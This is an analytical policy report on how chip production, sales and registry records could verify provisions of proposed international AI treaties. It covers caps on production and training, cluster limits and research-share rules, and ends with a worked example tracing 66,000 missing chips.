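| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | Not set | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

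The MIRI draft has the lowest limits, so it leaves the least room for counting errors. It would allow clusters larger than 16 H100s only in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. A cluster crosses the limit if it exceeds either the computing speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

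Packaging records would give inspectors the speed and memory of each chip model, so they could work out that eight B200s are enough to cross the limit. They would have to visit the site to learn whether eight B200s are together.

The draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which is further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty could no longer keep people from having them, but it might still prevent major improvements to them.

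### Making and moving chips

Under MIRI's article on production, inspectors would follow new AI chips from the making of the memory and processor dies through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

A halt on AI chip production is the easiest provision to check with factory records. A single batch of AI wafers is a violation, so inspectors don't need an exact count or a yield estimate. They must have the wafer and mask records of every advanced fab, including those that say they make only phone or car chips. MIRI treats a worldwide halt as a fallback if tracking proves infeasible.

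None of these records would reveal a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide a fab capable of making leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. That could change if dangerous training someday needs much less computing power, since a smaller fab might then be enough. Even so, they expect the fab to be easier to find than a data center using its chips.

The Executive Council could also cap yearly production, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. Inspectors could use the packaging plants' test results to count a country's chips almost exactly and check whether it had stayed under its cap. The cap should be in units of computing power, since a million B200s have about 2.5 times the computing power of a million H100s.

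It is harder to decide what the cap should be, because the Council needs to know how many chips have worn out. The MIRI draft treats every broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. This allows a running account for each country:

chips that should exist = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − certified destruction

The factories supply only one of the five figures on the right, the number of chips made.

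A treaty may also restrict what kinds of chips companies make. MIRI would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips. A foundry can't make a new design without a new mask set, and someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that even a change to an existing design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several approvals. Foundry records would therefore show when a forbidden design reached production, but not the years of work engineers had already done on it.

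Other proposals would require chips to have certain features. For example, four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a remote off switch. A foundry can confirm that it printed an approved design, but this doesn't prove that the feature will withstand an attack or that the design has no hidden flaw.

Baker and colleagues call the record of such security features "mixed at best". In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would also distrust the other's chipmakers. One possible check is to scan finished chips and compare them with the agreed design, but researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably. Mistakes could be very expensive, because manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

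Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. Production data would be especially useful if chips were registered at the factory, because the number of new entries should match the number of packages that passed testing. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the owners and locations of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. If 1 percent of the entries were false, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Unregistered chips would show up only in the comparison with the factory total.

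Upstream data quickly becomes less useful once chips leave the factory. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and prior approval for any chip transfer, but the packaging plant's records would show only the first shipment, not later sales. TSMC's records of its sales to Sophgo could have been accurate even while the dies were going to Huawei.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, requiring the whole Executive Council to approve each transfer. Without this rule, a country could join the treaty, build up its factories and then withdraw. AI chips usually last only a few years, but a lithography machine can help make new ones for much longer. ASML's records would prove the first delivery of each EUV machine, but not always its current location.

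All these checks depend on access to factories, most importantly in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan's diplomatic position complicates joining a treaty with China. MIRI points out that Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors under a separate agreement.

MIRI cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as its precedent for monitoring factories. The treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, and weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left. Missiles need large vehicles, but AI chips fit in ordinary boxes, so inspectors would need the test records from inside the plant.

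### Chips that already exist

Scher and Thiergart estimate that all new chips come from fewer than 20 fabs, where inspectors could record each chip before it had an owner. But companies had already sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Some of these chips have since changed owners, moved to another country or broken, and no central registry has tracked them.

Old production records are still useful because they give the total number of chips that inspectors might have to find. That total is an upper limit on how many remain, and the records don't show who has them.

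The MIRI draft would give each country 120 days to locate all its clusters above 16 H100s, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list every chip's type, location, connections and any serial number, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

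An appendix to the draft sets out a slower schedule:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | Year 2 |

The appendix's staged schedule is probably more realistic than the article's 120-day deadline. MIRI expects the largest clusters to hold most of the chips, so the early stages would cover most of the computing power. But a government would have more time to hide its smaller clusters.

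MIRI proposes checking the declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A country's own authorities could compare every sale with the register, while foreign inspectors might check only a sample. MIRI argues that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

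That argument is reasonable for American chips bought before anyone expected a treaty, but sales records can be wrong. Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners was 50,000 too low. The records are also weaker evidence when the seller and the suspected buyer are in the same country. If China's government had secretly bought Ascend chips, foreign inspectors would rely on Huawei to reveal the sale.

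MIRI rates sales records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100s or more. For clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, it rates them as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own country but very useful to foreign inspectors. The rating for foreign inspectors seems optimistic, given how often small lots of chips change owners.

Another problem is that the draft exempts small owners, so anyone could legally keep a few chips outside the declared facilities as long as the set stayed below the limit. If such sets made up 1 percent of the world's stock, the registers would fall short of the production total by 200,000 H100-equivalents without anyone breaking the rules. A hidden cluster of several thousand chips could easily go unnoticed within that gap. Registering every chip would close the gap, but MIRI does not propose this because it expects few chips to remain outside declared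 facilities and hopes that whistleblowers will report new clusters.

Location checks could help keep the register accurate. MIRI's *Summary* describes a chip that exchanges signals with several servers, which measure how long its replies take. No signal travels faster than light, so each reply limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up.

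The method depends on the chip signing its replies with a secret key stored inside it. If the owner extracts the key, another machine near the server can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a determined government.

In 2024, secure versions built into new chips were expected to take at least two years. A separate tamper-proof device for existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors would have to find a chip before they could fit the device. A software update could reach chips in unknown locations, but MIRI notes that an owner could choose not to install it.

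Manufacturers could build location checks into every new chip from a certain date, and factory records would show how many chips should respond to those checks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take more than a year for new chips to make up most of the world's computing power. Older chips would still work, and a hidden cluster could consist entirely of them.

### Rules on what chips do

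For limits on training, upstream data provides at most a ceiling on how much computing a country could have done. The MIRI draft would instead require a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Foundry and packaging records don't cover data center cables, so someone would have to inspect the cables on site.

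Some rules require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. To enforce one, inspectors need to know that the developer tested the same model it plans to release, that neither side can steal the other's secrets, and that the test measures the danger well. Production records can confirm that a type of chip has a secure mode for running such tests, but they provide no evidence about the AI model or its test results.

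Two proposals from November 2026 deal with the use of AI to speed up AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours, chip type and purpose of all their work, and publish the totals after an audit. Companies would then shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, this research falls from about two-thirds of a company's total to about a fifth.

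In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A share depends on two numbers:

research share = chip-hours used for capabilities research ÷ all chip-hours used

Upstream data can help check only the total number of chips a company has, not how many it uses for capabilities research. Suppose a treaty caps that research at 15 percent of a company's chips, and a company declares 100,000 chips and uses 15,000 of them for it. If the company secretly uses another 10,000 undeclared chips for the same research, the true share is 25,000 out of 110,000, or about 23 percent. Production and sales records might reveal the extra chips.

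The company could instead take 10,000 of its declared chips and log their capabilities research as safety research. The true share of capabilities research would then be 25 percent, but the declared number of chips would still be correct. Only an auditor who examined the work could notice. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit audit error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research could be using 21 percent.

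*AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) describes the other November proposal, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A company could break this rule without buying, moving or switching on any extra chips, just by giving the new model research tasks on day 10 instead of day 60.

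Inspectors would need logs of what each model did and when. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all restrictions on AI research, including delays that don't mention computing, need verified records of computing use. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Upstream data could help inspectors notice that a company has more chips than its logs cover, but a company that rents its chips may not appear in any factory's or seller's records.

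### Chips or data centers

Researchers disagree about what inspectors should focus on. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centers, and give three arguments.

They doubt that inspectors could reliably find the data centers that matter, because a government could spread a training run across many small sites. Unusual cooling equipment might reveal a site, but they think a government could disguise it. Electricity use is also an unreliable sign. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years a cluster needing about 1.5 megawatts could replace one that needs 6 megawatts today.

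They also argue that chips are closer to what the treaty would regulate. Hundreds or thousands of data centers draw more than 5 megawatts, and some run classified government networks at sites no country would want foreigners to visit. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but inspectors would still waste many visits on buildings without AI chips.

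Scher and Thiergart's remaining argument is that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. This is a strong argument for tracking new chips, but a much weaker one for chips that left the factory years before the treaty, which inspectors have to find through sales records, informants or the data centers themselves. Scher and Thiergart accept that a treaty should monitor both chips and data centers, and expect chips to be the more reliable target.

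Koopmanschap and Barten think success depends on finding hidden computing power. If inspectors can't find it, they monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". Koopmanschap and Barten still don't recommend that researchers concentrate on detection, because progress may be easier on the other problems. They also note that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors only have to search for chips that were already hidden when the treaty began.

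These positions fit together fairly well. Tracking new chips keeps the hidden stock from growing, and searching for older chips determines how large that stock is at the start. Scher and Thiergart mainly explain how to track new chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten explain why tracking alone isn't enough.

Baker and colleagues list six main layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. To count as a layer, a set of methods has to cover every part of verification, including whether declared work is accurate and whether it follows the rules. Supply records could never do that, however good they were, so leaving them off the list doesn't imply that they are less important.

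One of the two layers that use external devices includes tracking chips from manufacture onward to rule out undeclared clusters. The other would instead use tamper-proof servers that refuse to run forbidden work. Baker and colleagues classify information from data center suppliers, financial audits and satellite images as supplementary because these sources cover too little or are too easy to evade. Like Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues expect tracking to keep working when a cheater splits its chips among small sites.

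A more serious disagreement is about trust. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking technically sufficient for new chips, but they assume that each country enforces it properly and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other. Baker and colleagues assume that a government may help its companies cheat. If they are right, a Chinese foundry's records would need support from inspections, interviews or the records of foreign suppliers before American inspectors could rely on them. Chinese inspectors would want the same support for American companies' records.

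### Verdicts by provision

The table assumes that inspectors have full access to accurate upstream records.

| Provision | Verdict | What upstream data would show | What else inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to AI chip production | Can prove a violation | Any AI wafers or packages at a known factory | A search for secret factories |
| Cap on production | Can prove compliance at known factories | Number and model of chips made | The number of chips that need replacing |
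| Ban on new chip designs | Can prove part | New mask sets in production | Evidence about design work |
| Required chip features | Can prove part | Use of the approved design | Scans and security tests of finished chips |
| Registration at manufacture | Can prove | Whether new entries match tested packages | Later checks of owners and locations |
| Limits on equipment transfers | Can prove the first delivery | Buyer and original site | Inspections for machines that have moved |
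| Limits on chip transfers | Can prove the first shipment | Number of chips and first recipient | Resale, customs and location records |
| Declaration of existing chips | Can only bound | The most chips that could remain | Sales records, searches and destruction records |
| Consolidation and cluster limits | Can only bound | How many chips of each model make a covered cluster | Site visits and network checks |
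| Training limits | Can only bound | The most computing a party's chips could have done, if ownership is known | Logs, sensors and re-running of declared work |
| Cap on research's share of compute | Can only bound the total | Whether the declared number of chips is plausible | Audits of what each chip did |
| Evaluation before release | No evidence | Only whether the chips support secure testing | The model and its test results |
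| Wait before a model helps build the next | No evidence | Nothing about when or how people use a model | Logs of the model's work |

### A tip about extra wafers

Suppose an employee tells the inspectorate that a fab finished 30,000 wafers of a chip like Nvidia's B200 in one quarter. Six months later, when nearly all of those chips should have been registered, the register contains only 380,000 of them.

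The inspectors first ask for the mask records, which confirm that the wafers carried this design. They then estimate that the wafers should have produced about 446,000 chips, assuming 62 dies per wafer, two dies per chip, a die yield of 60 percent and a packaging yield of 80 percent. That leaves 66,000 chips unexplained.

This isn't yet evidence of cheating. If only 51 percent of the dies worked, the same wafers would have produced 380,000 chips, and the register would be complete. A yield that low is plausible for such a large die, so the inspectors turn to the memory makers.

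Each chip needs eight stacks of HBM. At the higher yield, the packaging plant would have used about 4.46 million stacks, and at the lower yield about 3.8 million. The memory makers recorded deliveries of 4.46 million. If the plant reports using only 3.8 million, it should have about 660,000 stacks in storage, and the inspectors can ask to count them.

The plant can't produce the stacks, and its original test records show that 446,000 chips passed. The inspectorate now knows that about 66,000 working chips are missing from the register, which model they are and the earliest date anyone could have used them. Together they have the computing power of about 166,000 H100s. A training run using all of them in one cluster could exceed 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed training limit, in about six months.

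The inspectors still don't know whether anyone has switched the chips on. They may be in a warehouse, or a buyer in another country may have registered them there. Thousands of small owners may legally have a few each. If the chips are running, they need about 140 megawatts, which would be hard to hide at one site but much easier to hide across 20.

The inspectors can compare the serial numbers in the plant's test records with every country's register and cross off the matches. Shipping records should show who first received the remaining chips. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and a focused investigation. If those fail, inspectors could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of some clusters, and governments could impose partial penalties.

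If shipping records lead inspectors to an empty warehouse, the inspectors still have a list of serial numbers to look for in customs records, repair shops and data centers, and a named company whose staff they can interview. They have good evidence of a breach of the registration rules, but no evidence that anyone has trained a forbidden model.
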